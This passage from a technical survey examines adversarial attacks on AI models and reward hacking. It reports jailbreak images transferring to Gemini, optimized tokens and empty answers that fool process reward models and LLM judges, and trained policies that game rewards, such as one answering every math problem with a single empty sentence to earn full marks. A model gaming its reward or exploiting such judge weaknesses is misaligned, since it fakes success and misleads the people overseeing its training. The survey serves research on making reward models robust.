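Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may fail to transfer to other models because the attacker has too much freedom. By their rough count, there are at most about 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens but about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ images of the size they used. Among so many images, a search can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, without finding a weakness that other models share. Neither this explanation nor the similar count by Qi and colleagues depends on continuity.

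Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Two networks can give the same output for every input even if their internal vectors are rotated relative to each other. Text that fools one will then fool the other, because each network converts the text into its own vectors. But a vector optimized for the first network and inserted into the second will probably point in an irrelevant direction. If the rotation is random, the share of the effect that carries over is negative half the time and averages zero. Its typical size in 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, as for the random token directions in the earlier worked example. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image in an adapter model works like an inserted vector, because each model maps images into the embedding space in its own way.

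Their experiments fit this account. Text attacks transferred between adapter models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, although success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Soft prompts transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, which had nearly the same internal vectors, but not between independently developed language models.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked ordinary image classifiers. Changes to the pixels transferred from one classifier to another, while changes to the internal vectors mostly did not. Both kinds of change are continuous, so continuity alone doesn't prevent transfer.

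Discrete inputs don't guarantee that an attack transfers between models either. Images made to attack Chameleon-7B never worked on the larger Chameleon-30B. On a LLaVA model, they raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 32.5 points for the best text string. The images were made using an approximation of Chameleon-7B's discrete codes, which may explain some of this failure, since many of them didn't work even on Chameleon-7B once it used its real codes.

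Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that their failure to find transferable images did not mean that none existed, and more recent work reports better transfer. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) used images prepared on open models in an attack on Google's Gemini that succeeded on 38% to 53% of requests, depending on the test set. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) constrains the image during optimization to favour features that work across models, the kind of remedy that Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation suggests. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) claims highly transferable attacks on frontier models.

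## Does the same gap appear when the target is a reward model?

Both optimized vectors and optimized text can raise a reward model's scores, but no experiment seems to have compared the two on equal terms, so the size of any gap is unknown. In training, policies that write ordinary text and learn only from scores have reached nearly perfect rewards while solving almost none of their problems, so reward hacking doesn't require continuous outputs. Deliberate attacks are still much more effective than ordinary training. Against the same reward models, text policies designed to find errors succeeded 3.5 to 13 times as often as policies that had only been trained for too long.

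### What an attacker and a policy can change

An attacker and a policy both look for inputs that a fixed network misjudges. The attacker adjusts an input directly. Training a policy instead adjusts its weights φ, usually to maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π_φ ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, R is the reward model's score and E is the average over prompts and answers. The second term is a penalty for how far the policy's probabilities, π_φ, have moved from those of the starting model, π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

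A text policy's answers are discrete, but its average score varies continuously with its weights. Suppose a policy answers a question either with an honest attempt, which the reward model scores 1, or with an empty phrase, which the reward model wrongly scores 3. If the policy writes the phrase 10% of the time, its average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A slight change in the weights that raises the probability to 11% raises the average to 1.22. Training can build on such slight improvements, much as an embedding-space attack does. It can therefore move in small steps from a policy that rarely writes the phrase to one that nearly always does, even though no small step connects the two answers.

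Training can also follow a gradient without knowing the reward gradient, because

∇E[R(x, y)] = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log π_φ(y | x)],

where both gradients are with respect to the policy's weights. The score is only a number that multiplies the gradient of the policy's own log-probability. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about the network itself: every part of a text policy's computation is differentiable except the moment when it samples a token.

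The drawback is that the policy learns only from answers it samples. If each training step samples 512 answers, a phrase with a probability of one in a thousand appears in about 40% of steps. A phrase with a probability of one in a million appears about once in 2,000 steps, and an improbable string of gibberish may never appear. An attacker who has the reward gradient can move towards an input without sampling it first.

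Some training methods give text policies part of this advantage. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) uses reward gradients to propose changes to individual tokens, then checks each proposal against the exact reward before the policy learns from it. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses reward gradients while a model is writing and finds that they can be noisy or inconsistent in meaning. *RRPO* (2025) trains a speech generator that produces discrete tokens, replacing the sampling step with a smooth approximation so that the reward gradient reaches the policy directly. *RRPO* describes this as efficient but susceptible to reward hacking.

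The penalty for drift discourages unfamiliar answers but doesn't rule them out. In theory, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes the empty phrase once in a million answers, and the phrase scores 3 points more than anything else. With β = 1, the phrase becomes about 20 times as likely, or about 20 in a million. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 10¹³, and the best policy writes almost nothing else. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that hacking gets worse as a policy drifts from the reward model's training data. Some recent projects nonetheless omit the penalty, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

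A policy also has to use the same weights for every prompt, while an attacker can tailor an input to one. A flaw that affects only one prompt is therefore hard for the policy to exploit, because it adds little to the average reward. But if one phrase fools the reward model on every prompt, every prompt in the training set reinforces it, so in that respect a policy resembles a universal attack.

### Vectors and tokens against process reward models

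The most direct test is *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which examined three process reward models that score mathematical reasoning step by step. Skywork-1.5B and Skywork-7B estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward is the score of the last step. Qwen-7B is designed to find the first error, and the reward is the lowest score of any step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the reward is 0.8 under the Skywork rule and 0.2 under the Qwen rule.

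Tiwari and colleagues first edited solutions without optimizing anything. Rephrasing a solution lowered the average reward by only 0.02 on Skywork-7B and 0.01 on Qwen-7B. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted, lowered it by 0.45 and 0.85 respectively. Adding an unfounded assumption to the reasoning lowered Qwen-7B's reward by 0.78 but Skywork-7B's by only 0.15. The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are harder to interpret, because the paper describes Skywork as reliable at detecting the mismatch and Qwen as largely failing, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

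They then optimized additions to flawed solutions to raise the average reward. A single free vector substantially raised the scores of Skywork-1.5B, although they don't state the size of the increase. In the other runs, they restricted the additions to real tokens. The search started from mixtures of tokens, which it could adjust continuously, and gradually forced each mixture towards one token. The table shows the average reward for the eight solutions used in the search, which were to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, and for eight held-out solutions to problems from 2025.

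| Reward model | Problems | No addition | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 2024 | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 2025 | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 2024 | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork-7B | 2025 | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 2024 | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Qwen-7B | 2025 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

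On Skywork-1.5B, 100 tokens made flawed solutions score almost as high as possible, and the same tokens worked nearly as well on new problems. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork model's reward rose only from 0.287 to 0.352 at best, and Qwen-7B's fell.

These runs don't measure a gap between vectors and tokens. The vector run has no stated score to compare with the token runs, and one vector gives an attacker far more control than one token. Going by Fort's measurements, 100 tokens may be a fairer match for one vector. The token search also relied on a continuous approximation, so it was not purely discrete.

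The failure on Qwen-7B may be due more to the search than to the reward model. The search was meant to raise the score, but adding one token lowered it by 0.3. Some of the thousands of other available tokens would probably have lowered it less, though perhaps any text inserted between the question and the solution lowers this model's score. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the lowest-score rule protects Qwen-7B, because raising one step's score can lower another's. They did not test this explanation by changing the rule.

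They also measured how far the reward stayed high when they slightly perturbed the added tokens. For Skywork-1.5B, the high-reward region around the 100 optimized tokens had 2.2 times the volume of the region around random tokens. Although a broad region should be easier to find and stay in, its size didn't predict whether the attack would work. Qwen-7B had an even larger region around its optimized tokens, and a larger contrast with random ones, yet its rewards did not rise.

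### Policies that hack the same reward models

Tiwari and colleagues next trained a small chat model on the 2024 competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen-7B as the reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The chat model then answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

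The reward model that had completely resisted the token search was the one that training exploited fastest, so resistance to one search is weak evidence of resistance to another. Only the token attacker had the gradient, but it had to add text to a flawed solution, and the errors in that solution continued to lower the score. The policy had more freedom because it could leave out the mathematics altogether. A single sentence without any mathematical claims contains no error, so the lowest-score rule gives it full marks.

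The policy exploited Skywork-1.5B differently, by writing elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the reward gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing their mathematical content. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training, the policy's average reward was 0.246, so style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but better mathematics can't explain most of it, since accuracy stayed close to zero.

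Rephrasing had hardly affected ordinary solutions in the earlier test. That test used the larger Skywork model, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest why checking a reward model on ordinary text can be misleading. Training moves the policy towards wording that the reward model scores too highly, even if that wording is rare in the test set.

The competition problems may have made hacking more likely. The policy could solve almost none of them at the start, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, and writing impressive-sounding or empty text was the easiest way to raise its score. A stronger policy or easier problems might have made real improvement more likely. The experiment shows that a text policy can hack a process reward model severely, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

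The same kind of collapse has occurred with a different type of reward model. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen language model to compare a policy's answers with a reference solution and return only yes or no. During one training run, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, with openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" that the reward model accepted as correct. Neither the reward model's text input nor its yes-or-no score was continuous.

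Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty answers, including punctuation marks and a blank space, on a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the Qwen judge accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, and Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 10.4% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. Even a low average can matter in training, because a policy can learn to give any one empty answer that is accepted often enough to be reinforced. Claude 4 accepted the most successful answer on 4.1% of the questions.

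How easily a policy can hack a reward model also depends on the labels the reward model learned from. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained by reinforcement learning against two process reward models, a conventional one and one that learned without human labels. The policies hacked both, but they took substantially longer to hack the unsupervised one and drifted less from the starting model. When the researchers used the conventional method to train another reward model on labels from the unsupervised one, the simplest form of hacking disappeared. The labels therefore seem to have mattered more than the training method. The policies wrote discrete text throughout, so continuity can't explain the difference.

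Process reward models may be unusually easy to hack. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, 2025) report that in reinforcement learning, scoring whole answers can work better than scoring individual steps. They suggest that step scores are noisier because accurate step labels are scarce. They also find that a reward model's accuracy on standard benchmarks may not match its usefulness in training.

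### Attackers and ordinary policies on equal terms

Most comparisons between an attacker and a policy change the medium, the access to gradients and the objective at once. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the objective. Its attacker is a language model that writes text and learns from scores, like an ordinary policy, but it is trained to write answers that score high on the target reward model and low on a second one. When the two scores differ this way, the target's score is probably wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary policy against the target for three times as long as it took to get the best results.

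An attack counted as successful if the target reward model scored the worse of two answers higher. People judged which answer was worse in every setting except one, which used another reward model instead.

| Target reward model | Judge of quality | Attacker | Over-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained for the test | Reward model | 100% | 7.6% |
| Skywork 27B | People | 100% | 20% |
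| Nemotron 70B | People | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | People | 79% | 18% |

The comparison somewhat favours the attacker. In the first row, it had four tries per prompt, and Bukharin and colleagues kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. People also judged only 50 samples for each method. Still, the differences are too large for these limitations to explain easily. The over-trained policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Its objective was a high score, which good answers can earn, while the attacker's objective was specifically to find mistakes.

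Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork 27B rewarded answers that only repeated the prompt, Nemotron 70B did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron 340B gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models.

Zhang and colleagues tested text further from ordinary language. Their attacker also learns from scores alone, but a fixed substitution replaces the tokens it writes with others before the reward model scores them, so a sensible sentence becomes gibberish. Before training, the gibberish scored an average of −18.2 on a leading Skywork reward model, and only 1.1% of it scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. After training, the average was 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5, and all 800 responses scored higher than GPT-5's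 answer to the same prompt. A second kind of substitution succeeded 97.6% of the time. On a reward model based on Qwen, the two substitutions succeeded 92.9% and 97.9% of the time.

Random tokens averaged −3.4 on the Skywork model, and none scored above GPT-5's answers. The attacker therefore had to search for rare high-scoring gibberish, and it found some without continuous inputs or a gradient from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues also scored shortened versions of the responses from the second substitution. The first seven-eighths of a response scored about 7, and the last eighth raised the score to more than 30. The search succeeded even though the reward did not rise steadily along the text.

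An ordinary policy would be unlikely to find such strings because it starts from fluent text and very rarely samples gibberish, whereas the substitution forces every answer out of normal language. Zhang and colleagues also removed the penalty for drift. Their results show that large errors exist and that learning from scores can find them, but they don't show that normal training would find them.

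### Training reward models to resist attack

If reward hacking exploits the same errors as deliberate attacks, reward models that resist attacks should also be harder to hack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this prediction on reward models and on models that rank search results. Both kinds of model score text, so a failure is easy to define. For a reward model, an attack succeeds when edits to a rejected answer raise its score above the preferred answer's.

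Each attack ran for up to 512 rounds of edits. One used the reward model's gradient to choose token swaps. Another needed no access to the reward model's internals and swapped in words that a separate language model suggested to fit the context. A third added typing errors and repeated, deleted or rearranged words. The table gives success rates against a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, with the average number of rounds in brackets, counting each failed attack as 512.

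| Training of the reward model | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Simple errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 93.3% (98) |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 89.0% (148) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 73.7% (226) |
| Combination of four methods | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 62.7% (276) |

The attack without gradients succeeded slightly more often than the gradient-guided one and needed about half as many rounds. Access to the gradient therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason attacks on text reward models succeed. Part of the difference may come from the size of the edits, since replacing a whole word can change a text more than replacing one token. Some swaps may also have improved a rejected answer, in which case a higher score would not be an error.

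Tamber and colleagues found that training reward models on perturbed embeddings helped only a little, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had found that similar training gave chat models much stronger protection against a token attack. Embedding-space and token attacks may have less in common when the target is a reward model. But the difference may instead come from the tests, because Tamber and colleagues perturbed the embeddings in a single step and gave their attackers a large budget, and they show that smaller budgets make models look more robust than they are.

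They then used the reward models to train Llama chat models. Policies drifted less from their starting model when the reward model had received the combined training, and least when that training was strongest. In comparisons judged by a language model, the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with hardened reward models won slightly more often than they lost. With the combined training at medium strength, they won 46% of comparisons and lost 40% to 43%, depending on the strength of the drift penalty. Less drift is consistent with less reward hacking but doesn't measure it directly, and the judge may have had its own weaknesses.

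The unhardened reward model was also useful. Deliberate attacks on its smaller version succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet with the weaker drift penalty, a policy trained against the 8-billion-parameter version beat the original chat model in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2%. A reward model can thus be easy to attack and still improve a policy, if training stops or the penalty limits drift before the policy finds the worst errors.

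Bukharin and colleagues measured hacking more directly by following the quality of a policy's answers over time. They added about 1,000 successful attacks to the reward model's training data as examples of bad answers and repeated the process once, after which their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the retrained reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later, which would help developers less if they can tell when to stop training. Finding the attacks and retraining also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 processor-hours.

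Performance was best with about 1,000 attack examples and fell when Bukharin and colleagues added more, perhaps because the examples were too similar. Zhao and colleagues used a simpler source of bad examples to harden their yes-or-no judge. They took only the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions and labelled them as wrong. These opening sentences usually contain no mathematics. The resulting judge accepted almost none of the ten empty answers, and its verdicts still agreed closely with people's. The training data excluded those ten answers but consisted of the same kind of text, so the test doesn't rule out other weaknesses.

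Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a generator to write faulty reasoning that a process reward model would accept, while the reward model learned to detect it. Using the resulting reward model raised accuracy on math problems by 3.4 percentage points over the best alternative reward model. This is evidence that the reward model is more accurate, but it doesn't measure how long the model would withstand a policy being trained against it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) sets up a similar contest but relies on a separate detector to handle the reward model's weaknesses. The detector reads the reward model's internal vectors and then guides the policy's training.

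*HARVE* (2026) changes the reward model without retraining it. Many reward models compute their score as w · h, where h is a vector that represents the text and w is a fixed list of weights. *HARVE* compares good answers with hacked ones to find the directions in which hacking moves h, then removes those directions from w. If w is (3, 4) and hacking moves h by (0, 2), the score rises by 8. Removing the second direction changes w to (3, 0), and the same movement no longer changes the score. *HARVE* reports better resistance to hacking in eight reward models on a test set of 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers. The method also illustrates how discrete inputs can trigger continuous weaknesses inside a text reward model.

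Such defences all start from known failures, and a policy may find others. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore doesn't accept adversarial training alone as evidence of robustness. It searches for many kinds of failure and counts one only after verifying that the alteration changed whether the reasoning was correct and raised its score.

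## Why do image and video generators exploit learned rewards so quickly?

Image and video generators exploit learned rewards quickly largely because developers can train them on the reward gradient, which takes far less computation than training on scores alone. The gradient seems to affect the speed of reward hacking more than its severity. In the closest available comparison, when two generators had reached the same reward, the one trained on scores alone had lost about as much realism as the one trained on the gradient. A generator that produces discrete codes also exploited its rewards, but it differs from the continuous generators in too many other ways to compare how quickly they did so.

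### How a generator learns from a reward

Most image and video generators are diffusion models or close relatives called flow-matching models. They start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by a text prompt. In flow matching, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe it, training mixes a real image x₀ with noise x₁ to get

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

and the network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. Suppose one pixel has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, so the difference is −1.2. Generation starts at −0.4 and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference at each of ten steps. If every prediction is right, each step adds 0.12 and the pixel ends at 0.8. Many generators work on latents, which are compressed vectors that represent the image, and a decoder turns the finished latents into pixels.

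Every operation in the denoising steps, the decoder and the reward model is smooth, so developers can score the finished image and work backward through all three to calculate how each of the generator's weights affects the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion this way in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

A policy gradient needs only the score from the reward, but it also requires the probability of each sampled image. Flow matching doesn't readily supply this probability, because the starting noise determines every later step. Liu and colleagues solve this by adding fresh noise at every step. Each step then draws from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, and training moves the centre towards the draws that led to high-scoring images.

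If the reward gradient passes back through every step, both methods estimate the same quantity, the slope of the average reward with respect to the weights. They differ in how precisely they estimate it. In an idealized case, an image consists of d numbers, the generator adds independent noise to each, and the reward is exactly linear. One reward gradient then gives the best direction exactly. A policy gradient from N samples points away from it at an angle whose cosine is about

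1/√(1 + d/N).

With 4,096 numbers, the angle is 86 degrees for 16 samples and still 45 degrees for 4,096 samples. With two numbers and 16 samples, it is about 20 degrees. The output is continuous in all three cases, so the reward gradient's advantage here depends on the number of dimensions. The advantage is smaller in real training because random errors partly cancel over many updates.

### Latent reward hacking in video

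Su and colleagues used reward gradients from a latent reward model to train Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward model had learned from pairs of better and worse videos, and its scoring layers then stayed fixed. In one run, the generator also kept training on real videos, which acts as a penalty on drift.

| Training step | Reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
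|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The motion scores correspond to clear movement in 49 of 72 test videos at the start, 39 at step 500 and 20 at step 1,000. Subject consistency, which measures how little the subject changes between frames, rose because motionless videos score well on it. Without the penalty, the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

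The paper reports the penalized run inconsistently. A second table gives 67.06 for motion and 60.01 for imaging quality at step 500, and the appendix gives 68.1 and 60.0. By these figures, imaging quality had dropped eight points and motion had hardly changed, but the table above shows nearly the reverse. A motion score of 67.06 isn't possible with 72 videos, since 48 moving videos would give 66.67 and 49 would give 68.06, so it may be a misprint for 68.06. The difference in imaging quality remains unexplained, though the figures may come from different runs. A separate training curve for the penalized setup shows no clear rise in reward over 2,500 updates. Some measure of quality fell in every version of the figures, but it's unclear which fell first or how much reward the generator gained.

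Su and colleagues blame the fast failure on three features of latent rewards. The latents are continuous, no decoder separates them from the reward model, and the gradient passes through only one denoising step. All three features were present in both runs, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Measuring that would take runs that change one feature at a time, for instance by rounding the latents to a codebook, scoring decoded videos, or passing the gradient through more steps. The reward models in these runs would also have to be equally accurate.

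Other aspects of the setup could have contributed. Generated videos already scored higher than real ones before training, at 0.666 against 0.551. The reward model also uses features from the generator's own early layers, which change as the generator is trained. The generator's score may therefore have risen partly because the layers supplying those features changed, which can't happen when a chat assistant has a separate reward model.

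One of the paper's side experiments suggests that the reward model's accuracy matters. Su and colleagues built four reward models that read from different layers and counted the updates with each one before the motion score fell below 30.

| Layer the reward model reads | Correlation with imaging quality | Updates before motion fell below 30 | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.54 | 850 | 76.4% |
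| 12 | 0.43 | 510 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 420 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 0.37 | 290 | 71.6% |

All four reward models scored continuous latents without a decoder, but the time to failure varied almost threefold. The generator kept its motion longer when the reward model's scores tracked imaging quality better, though four models are too few to establish this relationship firmly.

### Retraining the reward model alongside the generator

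Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, updates the reward model's scoring layers up to ten times for every update of the generator. The reward model learns to rank good real videos above both the generator's latest output and bad real videos. Without the bad real videos, it could succeed just by telling real videos from generated ones. The generator is trained to match the score of a real video with the same prompt. If the real video scores 1.2 and the generated one 0.7, the loss is 0.5, falling to zero once the generated video scores 1.2 or more. Another loss term pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real one.

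Retraining the reward model was not enough. In two runs that trained the generator toward a fixed high score instead of toward matching a real video, motion first rose to between 84 and 90, then fell to between 17 and 19. Another comparison started training with each kind of target from the same checkpoint. After 100 more updates, motion was 69.4 with the matching target and 56.9 with the fixed one. Limiting how much reward the generator is trained to reach therefore seems to matter as well as retraining.

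The paper reports that the full method had a motion score of 86.72 and averaged 84.05 over six quality measures, while the original generator averaged 81.38. But the appendix lists two runs of the same method at the same step with motion scores of 81.9 and 84.7 and six-measure averages of 81.0 and 81.4, which are no improvement on the original average. On a broader benchmark that includes how well videos follow their prompts, the method raised the score by about one point, from 83.96 to 84.92. The results also stop at step 600. One run with a fixed target still had a motion score of 78 at step 400 and collapsed by step 750, so a longer test of CoRe would be more convincing.

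### Reward gradients compared with scores alone

Clark and colleagues found that reward gradients raised a score for attractive images more than 200 times faster than DDPO, an early policy gradient method for diffusion models. The images improved at first, then became nearly identical. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes policy gradients as noisy and unstable, and reward gradients as efficient but at risk of producing high-scoring images of low quality. A faster method will reach any given failure sooner, so a fair test of the two methods has to compare image quality at the same reward.

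Shen, Li and colleagues come closest to such a test in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025). They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2.1, a reward model for human preferences, using several methods. Two of these, ReFL and DRaFT-LV, follow the reward gradient, while DanceGRPO is a policy gradient method. Trained annotators then rated images for 500 prompts.

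| Training | Final reward | Excellent realism | Excellent overall | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 480 |

The three methods reached almost the same reward. DanceGRPO lost about as much realism as ReFL, while DRaFT-LV lost none. DanceGRPO also scored worst on a separate test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, falling from 0.678 to 0.585, compared with 0.656 for ReFL and 0.636 for DRaFT-LV. These results don't support the hypothesis that reward gradients cause worse hacking, but they do support the claim about speed, because DanceGRPO used 20 to 30 times as many processor-hours. Shen and colleagues also saw noticeable changes in the images within 30 steps with reward gradients, but only after more than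 100 with a policy gradient.

The comparison isn't decisive. Three percentage points is only 15 of the 500 prompts. Shen and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, reimplemented the two reward-gradient methods themselves. The reward also rose by only about 3% in each run, and the methods might differ more under heavier training.

Liu and colleagues show more directly that an image generator can lose image quality even when training doesn't use the reward's gradient. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on tasks such as drawing the requested number of objects. An object detector and a set of rules determined the reward. For example, an image with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, accuracy also reached 95% and quality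 fell only to 4.01, though training took longer. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the trained and original models' predictions at each step.

Image quality may have fallen in that experiment because the reward never measured how good the images looked, rather than because the generator exploited the reward. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore, a learned model of human preferences, as the reward, measured quality did not fall even without the penalty, but the generator converged on a single style and produced almost the same image from different starting noise. The penalty prevented this too. It prevented most of the damage even though the generator's outputs were continuous in every run.

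### The decoder and the length of the gradient path

Image generators can hack rewards even when a decoder lies between them and the reward model. Clark and colleagues passed gradients through a decoder, and their images still became nearly identical. Hacking may be faster without a decoder, but testing this would require training the same generator both ways.

The evidence on path length partly supports Su and colleagues. Clark and colleagues varied how many of the 50 denoising steps the gradient passed through. Training on the last step alone gave the best reward for the computation used, and performance declined beyond ten steps. Longer paths made the gradients explode, or grow too large for stable training. A short path therefore speeds up optimization, although this experiment measured reward rather than hacking.

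Which denoising steps are trained also matters. Early steps set an image's broad layout, and later ones set its texture and colour. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX on the noisiest quarter of the process, on the final, cleanest quarter, or on all of it. For each of 200 prompts, they asked annotators to mark the most oversaturated, oversmoothed or least detailed result. Training on the final quarter produced markedly more hacking. Their method recovers a finished image from any stage in one calculation, so the gradient path was equally short in all three cases. The difference therefore seems to come from the last steps' control over texture and colour, where reward models have biases. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images and ImageReward overexposed ones.

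*Explore or Converge?* (2026) offers another explanation, that applying the same reward at many consecutive denoising steps encourages shortcuts. This could contribute to hacking but is probably not necessary for it, since Clark and colleagues report collapse across the methods they compared, including training on the last step alone.

### Which errors do generators exploit?

Clark and colleagues also showed that reward training can work as an adversarial attack. They replaced the reward model with an image classifier and rewarded the generator when the classifier mistook its pictures of mice, dogs and bears for cats. The generator learned to add catlike textures while leaving the animals' shapes mostly unchanged. The training procedure was the same as for an aesthetic reward, except for the objective.

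Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that ordinary reward training exploits the same kind of error. A reward is sharp at an image if a tiny change to the pixels would lower the score a great deal. Their method replaces each score with an estimate of the lowest score nearby:

r(x − ρ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖),

where ρ is the size of the change. Suppose one image scores 5 but drops to 2 after a tiny change, and another scores 4 and drops only to 3.8. Ordinary training prefers the first image, and the modified reward prefers the second.

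During one training run, sharpness rose as image quality fell, as measured by two other reward models (correlations of −0.80 and −0.67). These correlations compare stages of the same run, so both changes could simply come with longer training. The method's effect on training is better evidence. AlignProp, another reward-gradient method, raised the HPSv2.1 reward on one test set from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the modified reward, which also allows for small changes to the generator's weights, HPSv2.1 reached 32.02 and PickScore rose to 21.53. People also preferred the results in a study, but Kim and Sim treat it only as supporting evidence because it had just 17 participants.

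The sharpness of learned rewards fits the account of embedding-space attacks, in which many tiny changes add up. But Kim and Sim tested only reward gradients on continuous images, so their results don't show whether policy gradients exploit sharp rewards less. Random sampling might smooth out narrow peaks in the reward, but it did not preserve more quality in the experiment with FLUX.

Another remedy keeps the reward gradient but removes errors that don't depend on the prompt. Shen and colleagues score each image twice, once with words for a desired quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with words for an undesired one, and train on the difference. If the reward model adds 0.5 to any reddish image regardless of the words, the 0.5 appears in both scores and cancels. After this training, annotators rated 38.9% of FLUX's images excellent for realism, up from 8.2%, while the ordinary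 HPSv2.1 reward stayed at 0.289. Training on a reward gradient can therefore improve a continuous generator substantially, at least when the reward leaves out some of the reward model's biases.

Errors can also concentrate where a reward model had little training data. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of policy gradient methods for images and video, describes a remedy called GARDO that treats hacking as a search for regions where the reward model is uncertain. This agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that the generator's videos moved away from real ones in the features the reward model uses. In those features, only 1.3% of each video's nearest neighbours came from the other group, whether real or generated.

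### Generators that produce discrete codes

Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek, generates an image as a sequence of discrete codes, which a decoder turns into pixels. A reward gradient can reach the decoder's input but can't pass through the choice of a code, so developers normally train such a generator on reward scores rather than the gradient.

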